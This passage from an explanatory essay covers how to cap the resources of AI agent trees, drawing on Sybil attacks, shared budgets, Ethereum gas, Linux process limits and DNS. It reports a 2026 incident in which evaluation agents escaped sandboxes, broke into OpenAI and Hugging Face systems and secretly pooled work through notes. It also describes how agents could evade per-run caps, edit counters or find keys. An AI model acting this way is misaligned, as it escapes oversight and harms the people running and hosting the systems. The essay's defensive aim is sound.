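| 6 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500% |

Even with a cap of 10, the task takes 2,000 turns, less than twice the 1,115 needed with a cap of 50. A cap of five would stop the task, because the notes would take up every turn in each run, but it would also leave almost no room for anything longer than the five-turn login repair.

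The restart figure of five is an assumption. It may be about right for a project with a clear checklist, where a new run reads three files, does its work and writes one entry. It is probably too low for a hard debugging problem, where much of what the agent has learned is difficult to write down. The formula also assumes that the work divides into pieces that each fit into one run. Many large projects do divide well enough. Carlini's team of agents, for example, finished its compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions.

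A low cap can still slow an agent down, depending on what starts the next run. If software starts it immediately, the delay is small. With the hourly script and its cap of 20 turns, the 1,000-turn task would take 67 runs and finish in less than three days. If a person has to start each run, they have 67 chances to read the notes and stop the project.

A developer can also cap the number of runs. If 45 of the 50 turns in each run are useful, a cap of three runs limits the agent to 135 useful turns. Without a limit on the number of runs, or on who can start one, a cap on the turns in each run does little to contain a long project.

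### When new identities are cheap

The same weakness affects any limit applied separately to each identity, whether that is a run, a sub-agent or a customer account. Douceur analyzed it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that don't know one another share storage or processing. Such a network might store a file with several members so that no single member can destroy every copy. This protection fails if one member pretends to be many, which Douceur called a Sybil attack, and ends up with all the copies.

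A network could try to prevent the attack by making every new identity prove that it has some resource, for example by solving a computational puzzle within a short time. Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still present ten identities. If the network tests identities at different times, the attacker can present any number of them by reusing the same resources for each test.

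Caps on the number of agents running at once have much the same weakness, because each sub-agent that finishes frees a place for another. Douceur noted that storage is a partial exception. A network can require a member to store data and keep checking that it is still there, so the member cannot reuse the space for another identity. By the same logic, a limit per identity is stronger when each identity has to hold something scarce for as long as it exists.

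A per-identity limit is therefore only as strong as the barrier to getting a new identity. If an email service allows each account 50 messages a day, an agent trying to send 10,000 in one day needs 200 accounts. When accounts are free and take a minute each to create, the limit delays the agent by less than three and a half hours. The same limit is a serious obstacle if each account requires a check of the owner's passport.

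| What the limit applies to | What another one typically costs | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | A few turns spent on notes | The harness or the job scheduler |
| Sub-agent | One tool call with a task description | The harness |
| Key (a secret code that identifies a program to a service) | A short request from somebody with access to the account | The service that issues keys |
| Account | An email address, phone number or payment card | The service |

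Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a large network cannot realistically rule out Sybil attacks. Developers can act as that authority for their own agents and add up the counts across them, because the harness starts every sub-agent and the developer's own software usually starts every run.

Outside services have a harder job. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate the attack. But in practice, the authority has to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two identities, which is expensive in a large system. It also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

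Anthropic warns in *Scaling Managed Agents* that an attacker who steals the access tokens in an agent's environment can start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. A cap on each session does almost nothing to stop this attacker, who can easily start another. Anthropic therefore kept the tokens where code that Claude writes cannot reach them. It was reluctant to rely only on tokens with limited permissions, because that means guessing what an increasingly capable model cannot do with them.

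Charging for identities does not always solve the problem. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that tying influence to a scarce resource does not guarantee that more influence costs proportionally more. With some resources, people can gain influence at a discount by copying identities, delegating or pooling what they have. For example, a service might charge for accounts but let each account create any number of free keys. If the service limits requests per key, an agent can double its allowance for free by creating a second key. The service should limit requests per account instead, because accounts cost money.

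### Separate runs that pooled their work

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. During the tests, agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

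OpenAI had launched the agents separately, and they were supposed to work independently, but they left one another messages, divided up tasks and continued work that others had begun. OpenAI wrote that this let them "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations". The unauthorized communication often began with a note one agent had written to itself as a memory aid. Other agents found the note and realized they could collaborate.

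A per-run counter would have measured each agent's share of the work without showing that the shares belonged to a joint project. A budget shared by an agent and its descendants would have had the same problem, because these agents had not started one another and had no common parent. To count their work together, OpenAI would have needed a counter for the whole evaluation or for a service that all the agents used.

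High combined activity by agents can alert people to a problem, but they still have to find out what it means. On July 4, before the break-in at Hugging Face, sustained heavy use by agents made one such internal service unavailable. OpenAI investigated, took the service offline and made several security fixes, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was.

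The incident also provides some evidence about the size of limits on individual runs. OpenAI gave the agents different allowances of reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working through a problem), some far larger than any in its products. It found that the longer a model was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe its environment and eventually join the shared activity. OpenAI also says in its summary of the incident that some agents pursued increasingly risky strategies as they used more reasoning effort.

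Difficult tasks contributed as well. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task has no correct answer to submit, so it may keep going until its allowance runs out. A lower limit would have ended many such runs before their riskiest stage, which suggests that a cap on each run can reduce misconduct as well as cost. But a lower limit would have interfered with OpenAI's aim of measuring the models' maximum ability, and it would not have removed the discoveries that finished runs had left for others.

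*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an assessment by members of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, some with budgets lasting days. It found that activity fell after many runs ended, for reasons that remain unclear. If the end of those runs caused the decline, timing may have mattered, because agents that reach their caps at different times leave others running, which can continue from the notes.

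### Ordinary continuation and deliberate evasion

One task may be spread over 23 runs because a person or a scheduler kept restarting the agent to finish the work, or because the agent knew about a limit and arranged for its work to continue past it. A log that shows only the spread is not enough to distinguish ordinary continuation from deliberate evasion.

Ordinary continuation is well documented. Anthropic builds features for it and recommends it, and developers describe doing it every day. The people involved have nothing to hide. A cap on each run still keeps a single run from becoming too expensive, which is what many of them want, but it doesn't limit the project as a whole.

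There is much less evidence that agents deliberately split up work to get around a limit. The July incident comes closest, because some of the agents recognized that they were going beyond their instructions, and their joint work could continue after any single run ended. But OpenAI describes agents trying to pass the test's automated grader, not trying to get around a limit on turns or tokens. The shortage of recorded cases is only mildly reassuring, because a harness that doesn't keep its counts between runs is unlikely to detect an agent that exploits this.

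A developer can prepare for both without knowing which is more likely, because the same count covers them. The count should last as long as the notes, so if a project's notes survive for a month, every run that opens them that month should add to one total. Claude's memory directory would make this fairly easy. According to Anthropic, the developer's application carries out every operation on the files, so it could keep the total and block access to the notes once the project reached its limit. It would have to store the total outside the directory, because Claude can edit or delete anything inside.

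OpenClaw already keeps the kind of record this would require. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the software records the parent and the parent's exact session, and the model cannot supply or change these facts. Before a sub-agent gets access to stored memory, OpenClaw checks every link in its chain of parents. If somebody has reset one of the parents since the sub-agent started, the sub-agent loses that access, and a current session has to start it again. The checks seem to be for privacy, since they keep one person's memories out of other people's conversations. But a harness could use the same chain to count each sub-agent's turns against the project at the top.

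This method misses notes that an agent keeps elsewhere. A coding agent can write its plans into the project's own files, and a new run can read them there without a memory directory. For coding agents, it may be better to attach the total to the code repository. A summary of a conference talk on long-running agents (AI Engineer, 2026) lists a repository, the progress file and the list of features among the things that later sessions rely on.

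Recording who started each run would also help. A company could let its employees start as many runs as they liked but let software or agents start no more than five in a row. If each run were capped at 50 turns and used five of them to restart the work, an agent could do at most 225 turns of useful work before a person had to approve more. The approval is only useful if the person reads the notes.

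## One budget shared by a whole tree of agents

A harness can stop a tree of agents from raising its total limit through delegation by taking every new allowance out of an existing one. Suppose a main agent may make 1,000 tool calls and gives 300 of them to a sub-agent, leaving 700 for itself. The sub-agent can pass some of its 300 to agents below it, but it cannot create more, so the whole tree stays within the original 1,000.

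If the harness instead gives each new agent its own full limit, the total grows with the number of agents. The next table compares the two rules for trees in which every agent starts five sub-agents.

| Maximum depth | Agents, including the main one | Total if each gets 1,000 calls | Total if they divide 1,000 calls | Average share when divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
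| 1 | 6 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 167 |
| 3 | 156 | 156,000 | 1,000 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 3,906,000 | 1,000 | 0.26 |

A divided budget also limits how many agents can ever exist, which a cap on the number running at once does not. If starting a sub-agent uses one tool call, a budget of 1,000 calls allows at most 1,000 sub-agents over the life of the tree, including those that have finished.

### Why the total cannot exceed the first allowance

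The proof takes a few lines. Let B(a) be the allowance of agent a, and let u(a) be the number of calls the agent makes itself. For an agent with sub-agents c₁ to cₖ, the harness enforces this rule:

u(a) + B(c₁) + … + B(cₖ) ≤ B(a)

Let T(a) be the number of calls made by agent a and all its descendants together. The claim is that T(a) never exceeds B(a).

1. If an agent has no sub-agents, T(a) = u(a), and the rule gives u(a) ≤ B(a).
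2. If the claim holds for all of an agent's sub-agents, then T(a) = u(a) + T(c₁) + … + T(cₖ) ≤ u(a) + B(c₁) + … + B(cₖ) ≤ B(a).

The claim holds for the deepest agents, then for the agents directly above them, and so on up to the main agent, whatever the tree's depth or fan-out.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a system of coding agents. Each budget has six parts, including tool calls, tokens and seconds, and the rule must hold for each part separately. The harness can reject a planned tree before any model runs. A budget check during the run takes 0.65 microseconds, so the delay is no reason to leave it out.

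The theorem assumes that the software knows in advance how much of the budget each tool call will use. This is true when the budget counts calls, since each call uses one. It is harder with tokens or money, because the length of a model's response is unknown until the model has written it. When the amount varies, Talluri and colleagues get a weaker guarantee, which holds on average or with high probability.

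In the worked example, a main agent with 100 calls gives its three sub-agents 50, 35 and 15. These add up to 100, so the example satisfies the rule only if the main agent makes no calls of its own, which means it could not check the results or clean up after a failure. A sensible harness would reserve some calls for the main agent.

### Splitting the budget or sharing a pool

A harness can let all the agents draw on one common counter instead of dividing the allowance in advance. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared these arrangements by having three sub-agents each try to make one model call at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, but the software estimated 31 beforehand to be safe.

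| Arrangement | Budget | Calls made | Spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Common counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, each sub-agent read the counter, found enough money for its own call and went ahead before the others had recorded theirs. Each check was correct for a single call, but the three calls together exceeded the budget. The trials were almost identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice.

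A lock lets only one agent at a time check the counter and subtract from it. The first sub-agent reserved 31 units, which left 29, too few for either of the others. After the call, the harness returned the eight unused units, so 37 remained. That would have been enough for one more call if a refused sub-agent had tried again.

Splitting 60 units equally gave three sub-agents 20 each, so none of them could start, although 60 units would have covered what two calls would actually have used. This starvation gets worse as the tree grows. Dividing 1,000 calls equally among 156 agents leaves each with six, too few for many ordinary tasks.

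Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, reduce starvation by keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve and returning whatever a finished agent did not use to a common pool. They also suggest dividing the budget by expected difficulty, or letting agents request an amount up to a ceiling. The ceiling matters for containment because a hijacked agent could otherwise request the whole budget. A common pool also needs ceilings, because without them one runaway sub-agent can empty it and stop all the others.

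### Three designs from 2026

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that splits budgets, which can cover tokens, tool calls and dollars. When a parent agent delegates work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. If the parent has a limited amount of a resource, the child cannot have an unlimited amount. Without that rule, an agent with ten tool calls left could start a child with no limit on calls.

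Version 0.0.3 of the library broke the guarantee by accepting negative amounts. An agent with 1,000 calls could give a sub-agent −500 and end up with 1,000 − (−500) = 1,500. The proof then fails at its first step, because an agent with an allowance of −500 has exceeded it before making any calls. Version 0.0.4 accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. It also fixed a bug that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi's experiments test whether agents get a customer's confirmation before changing a booking, so they provide no evidence about budgets.

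*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) instead charges every action to the agent that performs it and to all the agents above it. Suppose the main agent has a limit of 1,000 calls, its sub-agent 300, and a helper below that 100. When the helper makes a call, all three counters rise by one, so the main agent's counter covers every call in the tree. The sub-agents' limits can safely add up to more than 1,000, because each limit caps an agent's calls without reserving any for it. This reduces starvation while still preventing one sub-agent from using the whole budget.

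Zhang's system can also reserve part of the budget before an action, setting aside the most that the action could use. Afterward it charges the actual amount and releases the rest. For a model call, it reserves one call and the largest number of tokens that the settings allow. If it can establish that the action never started, it releases the whole reservation. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reservation.

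Settlement can still fail after the action has taken effect, and correcting the account cannot undo an action such as sending an email. When settlement fails this way, Zhang's system keeps the reservation open so that the recovery software can deal with it later.

In Zhang's main test, the system completed all 33 tasks with no unauthorized effects, but this measures permissions more than budgets. The system counts a model call once even if it has to retry the request, so a cap on calls does not exactly cap requests. The difference was small in another test, where the system recorded 189 calls and made 195 attempts over 12 runs with a real model.

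Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, includes measures of possible harm in the budget. There are six ceilings:

- delegation depth
- the total "blast radius" of the resources used
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- computing cost

No limit can increase when one agent delegates work to another. The new agent also inherits the amount its parent has already used, so delegating does not reset the count.

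The blast radius is a score from 0 to 1 for how much damage a resource could cause. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. By default, the ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value with each delegation. If the main agent has a ceiling of 1.0, its sub-agent gets 0.7 and can't touch the database. An agent at depth three gets 0.343, which rules out the team document but allows changes to two calendar entries. This ceiling suits containment better than a plain count of calls, if someone has scored the resources sensibly.

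Muruaga's theorem covers a single chain of delegations, not a whole tree. It proves that a sub-agent cannot reach more than its parent could, but two sub-agents with budgets of 0.7 each could together use 1.4, more than the parent's 1.0, unless the software also adds up their use. The system gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, and 99% of its checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop-class processor. Muruaga designed the scenarios, so they show that the software follows its rules, not that it would withstand an independent attacker.

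### What common frameworks provide

These designs are unusual. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used products, including LangGraph, CrewAI, and OpenAI's and Google's toolkits, and found that all had iration limits and timeouts but none had a rule to keep delegated budgets within the parent agent's budget. They were arguing for their own framework, and the products may have changed since January 2026. Pydantic AI, another popular framework, has a setting for total tokens. Khan cites a bug report about a multi-agent example in Pydantic AI's documentation that failed because of its own default token limit.

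Developers can add a shared budget themselves. Khan wrote an adapter of about 40 lines for Rig, an agent framework in the programming language Rust, without changing Rig. Given 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, the harness completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. In another run, four sub-agents working at the same time spent a total of 4.00 cents.

The harness stopped with almost a cent unspent because it reserved 5.64 times the actual cost on average. A task cost about 0.18 cents, so the typical reservation was slightly over one cent, more than the 0.96 cents left. Reserving less would leave less of the budget unused but make overspending more likely. Khan found that counting the tokens in each request first gives a more accurate estimate but adds about one to two seconds to every call.

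### Ethereum's gas limit

Ethereum, a network that runs small programs called contracts, had to solve a similar problem in 2016. The person who starts a transaction pays for an amount of gas, and each step of the program uses some of it. A contract can call another contract and pass gas to it, so all the calls in one transaction draw on the gas supplied at the start.

Ethereum originally had a depth limit as well. According to RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas*, a contract could pass on all its gas, and each call used so little that extremely long chains were possible. To prevent these chains from crashing the software, Ethereum limited them to 1,024 calls, and any call beyond that failed.

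This protection gave attackers a way to make somebody else's contract fail. Suppose an auction contract refunds the previous bidder by calling another contract, and its author forgot to handle a failed refund. An attacker could make nested calls to reach depth 1,023, then call the auction. The auction would run, but its refund call would fail, even with plenty of gas left.

Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, proposed a change that would end such attacks. Under the new rule, a contract can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas and keeps at least 1/64 for itself. After d calls, the share of the original gas that remains is therefore at most (63/64)^d:

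| Calls in the chain | Largest share of gas left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,024 | 0.00001% |

A transaction would have to start with about ten billion units of gas to have 1,000 left after 1,024 nested calls, even if the calls themselves used none. The old depth limit still exists, but RareSkills calls it practically unattainable. An attacker can no longer use it to make a call fail while plenty of gas remains.

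The proposal was mainly meant to raise the price of operations that read a lot of stored data. *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) says that attackers had been targeting the network for a couple of weeks and that it needed new prices. Since calls were going to cost more anyway, the designers could replace the depth limit without weakening existing guarantees. The change took effect at block 2,463,000 (Beregszaszi, 2017, *EIP-608*). *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (Bitslog, 2021) reports that Buterin also thought one limit, gas, was better than two. Bitslog agrees but considers safety the main reason for the change.

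A depth limit on agents could create the same weakness. Suppose a coding agent always starts a sub-agent to review its changes for security problems. If an attacker's instructions lead agents to keep delegating until they reach the maximum depth, the last agent cannot start a reviewer. Its change could then go through unreviewed, unless the harness blocks changes when the review fails to run. Budgets need similar rules, because an agent can also run out of allowance before a safety check.

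Agent systems probably shouldn't copy the fraction 63/64, because a tree of agents is rarely hundreds of levels deep and 1/64 of 1,000 calls is only about 15. But always reserving some calls for the parent would fix the example in which the main agent gave away all 100 of its calls. Depth caps also remain useful because instructions and reports can lose information at each level, and a budget doesn't prevent that.

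### Costs that arrive late

Software can enforce a shared budget only against activity it has already counted or reserved. In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials with a team of three agents, an agent used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000 before the software halted it. They report no violations of the budget rule in any trial, but that rule governs how the software divides the allowance and does not prevent an agent from exceeding its share during a single model call.

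Khan found the same problem in existing tools. When an agent with a two-cent cap was stuck in a retry loop, each of five common arrangements exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. Three limited turns or steps rather than spending. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they allowed the call that broke the cap. Khan's harness reserved each call's estimated cost before making the call and never exceeded the cap.

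Reservations create a problem of their own when a reply goes missing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of a team that may make two payments, with one allotted to worker A and one to worker B:

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator assumes that worker A has failed and takes back its allowance.
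4. Worker B uses that allowance to make another payment.
5. Worker A's original payment goes through.

The team has now made three payments with a budget of two. The mistake was to treat silence as proof that the payment had not happened. Zhu and Wang keep an uncertain payment charged until the system has authenticated evidence of the outcome. If the evidence never arrives, the team loses that part of its budget permanently. Their ledger must always balance:

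available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

The design stayed within budget in simulated crashes, retries, duplicate messages and network failures. With this design, though, an unreliable service could gradually use up the budget without completing any work.

The risk of a network failure also affects the choice between splitting and pooling. If two groups of agents lose contact when one payment remains in a common pool, and both are allowed to spend it, they could make two payments. Zhu and Wang prove that groups which must keep working while disconnected need separate allowances in advance. On a single machine, a common pool is usually more convenient.

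The paper also covers agents with more than one parent, which the simple proof for trees leaves out. Two agents might ask the same reviewer for help and offer it the same ten calls. The reviewer should then have ten calls, but a harness that adds the offers together without checking where they came from would give it 20.

### Delays in spending caps

When agents keep working until a central system tells them to stop, the possible overshoot is

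overshoot = agents × calls per second × delay in seconds

If 100 agents each make two calls a second and the delay is 300 seconds, they could overshoot the limit by 100 × 2 × 300 = 60,000 calls. That is 60 times a limit of 1,000 calls. To keep the overshoot below 1,000, the delay would have to be less than five seconds.

Delays of several minutes occur in practice. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* states that its monthly spending caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and that users pay for any excess during that time. The same 100 agents could make 120,000 calls in that period, which would cost $2,400 at two cents a call.

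Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that caps use estimated costs so that they can act much sooner than the final bill would allow. It still warns that enforcement "isn't instantaneous" and suggests setting the cap slightly below the true limit. A large team of agents may need a much lower cap. If the agents can spend $2,400 during the delay and the true limit is $3,000, the cap would have to be $600.

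Users have reported large overruns. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer complains that usage in May 2026 reached €1,006.55 despite a monthly limit of €600. The post doesn't establish whether a delay caused the overrun. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions another developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after they had deleted every key. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would add $100.

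A provider's cap is still a useful backup because it works even if the harness fails. But it is too slow to be the main limit on a large tree of agents, and it restricts only spending with that provider. A harness that reserves calls in advance can stop the tree before the next action. It should reserve calls for any irreversible action, such as sending 60,000 emails, because a refund from the provider would not undo the action.

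### What the budget does not measure

Even a perfectly enforced budget doesn't limit resources it doesn't count. Sikaroudi's library doesn't include model prices, so the dollar budget never falls unless the developer's application reports the amounts spent. Khan points out a similar gap with models that reason at length before answering. Providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual limit on output may not cover, so a reservation based on that limit can be too small.

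Another weakness of a tool-call budget is that one call can run a script with thousands of operations. For some kinds of harm, a developer can choose a better unit than calls. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and a company's database that counts how many different facts a family of agents has obtained. If a parent and its sub-agent request the same fact, the gateway counts it once. A sub-agent with a lower limit can get new facts only while the whole family's total is below that limit. This restricts how much data the agents can leak, however many calls they make. A person must also approve every sub-agent's access.

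### Where to keep the counter

None of these methods works if an agent can change the count. A budget stated in the prompt is only a request, and a budget in a file the agent can edit is not much better. In Zhu and Wang's design, a model can propose work but cannot create, settle or refund any allowance. A separate gateway checks for a signed permit before accepting an action.

Khan's library protects against a different problem, which is developers misusing a budget by accident. The Rust compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after giving it away. But code outside the library can ignore the budget and call the model provider directly.

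How well the counter must be isolated therefore depends on the agent's tools. If an agent can only look up orders, keeping the count in the harness's memory is probably safe enough. If the agent has a shell under the same user account as the harness, it may be able to edit the stored count, restart the harness or find the provider's key. A developer can prevent this by running the agent in a sandbox, keeping the counter on another machine and giving the key only to the gateway.

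The counter also has to outlast the run, or a new main agent will start with a full budget. Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the system allowed the attack because it keeps separate records for each session. Where possible, the service that carries out the action should keep one count for the whole project, and every agent, script and session should have to use the project's account.

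## What quotas in operating systems, networks and markets have shown

Long before AI agents existed, engineers had to limit programs that start other programs and requests that lead to more requests. They left good records of how their limits failed and what they changed afterward. In most of these cases the limit was a reasonable size, but the software counted over the wrong scope or could not act on the count.

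### Fork bombs and process limits

A process is a running program, and on Unix systems such as Linux any process can start others. A fork bomb is a program that only starts copies of itself, each of which does the same. If every process starts one copy per round, one process becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and 32,768 after 15, which is about how many process numbers Linux traditionally had. Once all of them are in use, nobody can start a program, including an administrator trying to log in and stop the bomb.

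Limiting how many copies each process can start would not do much to stop a fork bomb, because even with a limit of two, the processes would still multiply exponentially. Unix systems instead limit the total number of processes that belong to one user. Every copy in a fork bomb belongs to the same user, so they all share one limit. When the user reaches it, the system refuses to start more of that user's processes, and everybody else can keep working.

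A count per user is too coarse when one account runs many unrelated services. Linux later added control groups, or cgroups, which organize processes in a hierarchy and distribute resources along it (*cgroup v2*, Linux kernel documentation). A new process joins its parent's group automatically. The pids controller, a part of cgroups, caps the number of processes in a group. Sarai (2015) explains in a source code comment that a parent group's count includes all the groups beneath it, so a program cannot get around the parent's limit by splitting its processes into subgroups.

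Operating systems need a separate limit on the number of processes because an idle process uses very little memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, a system can easily run out of process numbers without reaching any memory limit. A spending cap on a tree of agents could similarly fail to limit how many agents run at once. A thousand sub-agents that mostly wait might cost little and still take up every available database connection.

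The pids controller also shares some limitations with caps on agents. It imposes no cap unless an administrator sets one. It checks the count only when a process tries to start another, so if an administrator lowers the cap of a group with 500 processes to one, all 500 keep running. A process that ends no longer counts toward the cap, so there is no limit on the total number started over time.

When a limit on a parent group blocked a new process, Linux used to record the event in the smaller group where the request came from. An administrator watching the parent group could not easily tell that its limit had taken effect. Linux now records the event in the group whose limit the process hit. A harness with budgets at several levels should likewise record each blocked request at the level whose budget blocked it, or the person reading the log may raise the wrong budget.

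### Counting across nested namespaces

Containers made per-user counts unreliable in a new way. A container is a group of processes that run as if they had a computer to themselves. A user namespace can provide part of this separation by giving the container its own set of user identities. But Linux still counted some resources, including processes, for each user across the whole machine. Gladkov (2020) pointed out in *Per user namespace rlimits* that one user's containers could therefore interfere with one another.

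In an example from Gladkov's *Reimplement RLIMIT_NPROC on top of ucounts*, a service runs a program in one container with a limit of one process, then tries to run a program in a second container with the same limit. The second program fails because the user already has one process, even though the second container is empty.

Gladkov's proposal keeps a tree of counters. When a process starts, Linux adds one to the counter for the process's namespace and to the counter for every namespace above it. A separate count for each namespace would be simpler, but a user could then get a new allowance by creating another namespace.

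In the discussion of *Count rlimits in each user namespace* (2021), Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, was at first unconvinced and wrote "I'm not seeing why this is necessary". He could understand why the limits might form a tree, with a master limit above the others, but he didn't see why the counts also had to form one.

Suppose a user with a limit of 100 processes creates ten namespaces, each with a limit of 100. This satisfies a rule that no namespace may have a higher limit than the user, yet together the ten can hold 1,000 processes. Muruaga's proof for chains of agents left the same gap. If every process also counts toward the user's total, the user cannot exceed 100.

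The tree also fixes the original problem. According to *Counts v. limits* (Biederman, 2021), when somebody creates a namespace, Linux records the current limit and keeps it as the outer limit. If the service had a limit of 100 when it created its two containers, each container can hold one process, and the outer count of two is far below 100.

The repair took some time to get right. According to Gladkov's change log, an early revision added a maximum "to avoid the fork bomb", and by April 2021 the proposal had reached its eleventh version. Developers who build shared budgets for agents should probably expect similar trouble. Zhang's Agent libOS already counts this way.

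### Work that nobody pays for

Control groups reliably count the processes that a container starts. But a container can also cause the operating system and its background services to do work on its behalf. *Houdini's Escape* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2019) found that Linux often did not count this work as the container's.

In experiments on the researchers' own machine and on an Amazon cloud server, a container without special privileges could use up to 200 times its limit on resources such as processor time. Some workloads in neighboring containers lost 95% of their performance. In a milder case, a container restricted to one processor core caused about three cores' worth of work, including its own.

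The natural fix is to trace each piece of work back to the container that caused it and count it against that container's limit. Gao and colleagues expected this to require a lot of kernel development and to slow the system down. They also doubted that the work should always count against the container. If the host computer keeps logs for its own purposes, it seems unfair to count them against a container. Some work has several causes, so any way of dividing it is unfair to someone. For those cases, they suggested a rate limit on the requests that trigger the work. A summary of a later project by Gao, in *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups*, reports that developers have fixed several flaws in container software, though this does not mean that Linux now counts all the work containers cause.

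Agents can easily cause work that isn't counted against their budgets. A coding agent that saves a change to a shared repository may trigger an hour of automated tests on other machines. If those tests include a review by another AI model, the agent has in effect started a second agent with one file edit. No harness records the reviewer as a descendant of the coding agent, so a budget for the coding agent and its descendants will not include it. To find such gaps, a developer has to list everything that an agent's actions can set off, including in systems that belong to other teams.

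### Limits on DNS queries

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as www.example.com into numerical addresses. A server called a resolver finds the address, often by asking several name servers in turn. Each name server can give the address, refer the resolver to other name servers, or reply that the name is an alias for another name, in which case the resolver starts again with that other name.

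Because one DNS request can lead to many queries, the 1987 DNS standard called for a bound on the work done for each request "EVEN IF SOMEONE HAS INCORRECTLY CONFIGURED SOME DATA" (quoted in a conference talk by Duan, a network security researcher). The standard did not give a number, and a good one is hard to find because ordinary requests vary so much. In theory, a resolver with no stored results needs three queries and three replies to find www.microsoft.com. In *NXNSAttack*, Afek, Bremler-Barr and Shafir (2020) measured 54 packets for microsoft.com, 102 for www.gov.uk and 388 for twitter.com.

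Afek and colleagues also found that an attacker could exploit this extra work by having a malicious name server refer a resolver to a long list of other servers without giving their addresses. The resolver tried to look them all up immediately. This could multiply the packets from one request by 1,621, compared with 2 for an older attack. They proposed capping the number of these look-ups a resolver makes for each request. In their tests on real queries, even a cap of one did not slow the resolver.

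The makers of DNS software responded with limits. In BIND, a widely used program from the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the new limit was 75 queries. This limit was meant for attackers, but it also stopped an ordinary request. According to a report in ISC's issue tracker, a customer's first attempt to look up google.de failed, while later attempts succeeded.

The later attempts probably succeeded because the resolver had stored the answers it found before reaching the limit. Each new attempt began with a count of zero and most of the work already done. An agent that reaches its turn cap and continues from its notes in a new run gets past the limit in the same way. In DNS this helped the customer, whose request was legitimate, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted the resolver to send more than 75 queries for one name.

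Andrews, a BIND developer, raised the default limit to 100. The repair had also made BIND count queries to the servers at the top of the system, so legitimate requests were more likely to exceed the old limit. Marcos (2020), an operator, reported raising it to 200 in *bind 9.16.7 Odd query error*, writing that this was "Too high for sure but nobody should get hurt."

#### When separate limits multiply

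By 2024, DNS resolvers had limits on several kinds of extra work. *CAMP* (Duan, Bearzi and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could combine these kinds of work. Suppose a resolver will follow up to 20 names from one reply, and each of those names leads to 20 more. The resolver makes 1 + 20 + 20 × 20 = 421 queries without exceeding the limit of 20 on any reply. A third layer brings the total to 8,421. A tree of sub-agents can grow the same way even if each one obeys a cap on its own children.

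The researchers tried such combinations on three popular resolver programs. The table gives the largest number of queries that reached the targeted server for each request from the attacker.

| Program | Two kinds of extra work combined | Three kinds combined |
|---|---|---|
| BIND | 136 | 731 |
| Unbound | 241 | 2,400 |
| PowerDNS | 99 | 97 |

PowerDNS did much better because it kept one count for the whole request. BIND and Unbound also had counters that should have limited the whole request, but they reset these counters when following an alias or a referral. An attacker could therefore restart the count by adding another alias. Of 56 public resolvers, over 80% could be made to multiply requests more than 100 times. Duan and colleagues recommended one quota per request that the resolver never resets, which is also how Ethereum's gas works within a transaction.

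ISC's *Release Notes* record how BIND's defaults changed:

| Version | Queries for one name | Aliases followed | Queries for the whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9.20.1 | 100 | 16 | No separate limit |
| 9.20.1 | 32 | 11 | No separate limit |
| 9.20.5 | 50 | 11 | 200 |

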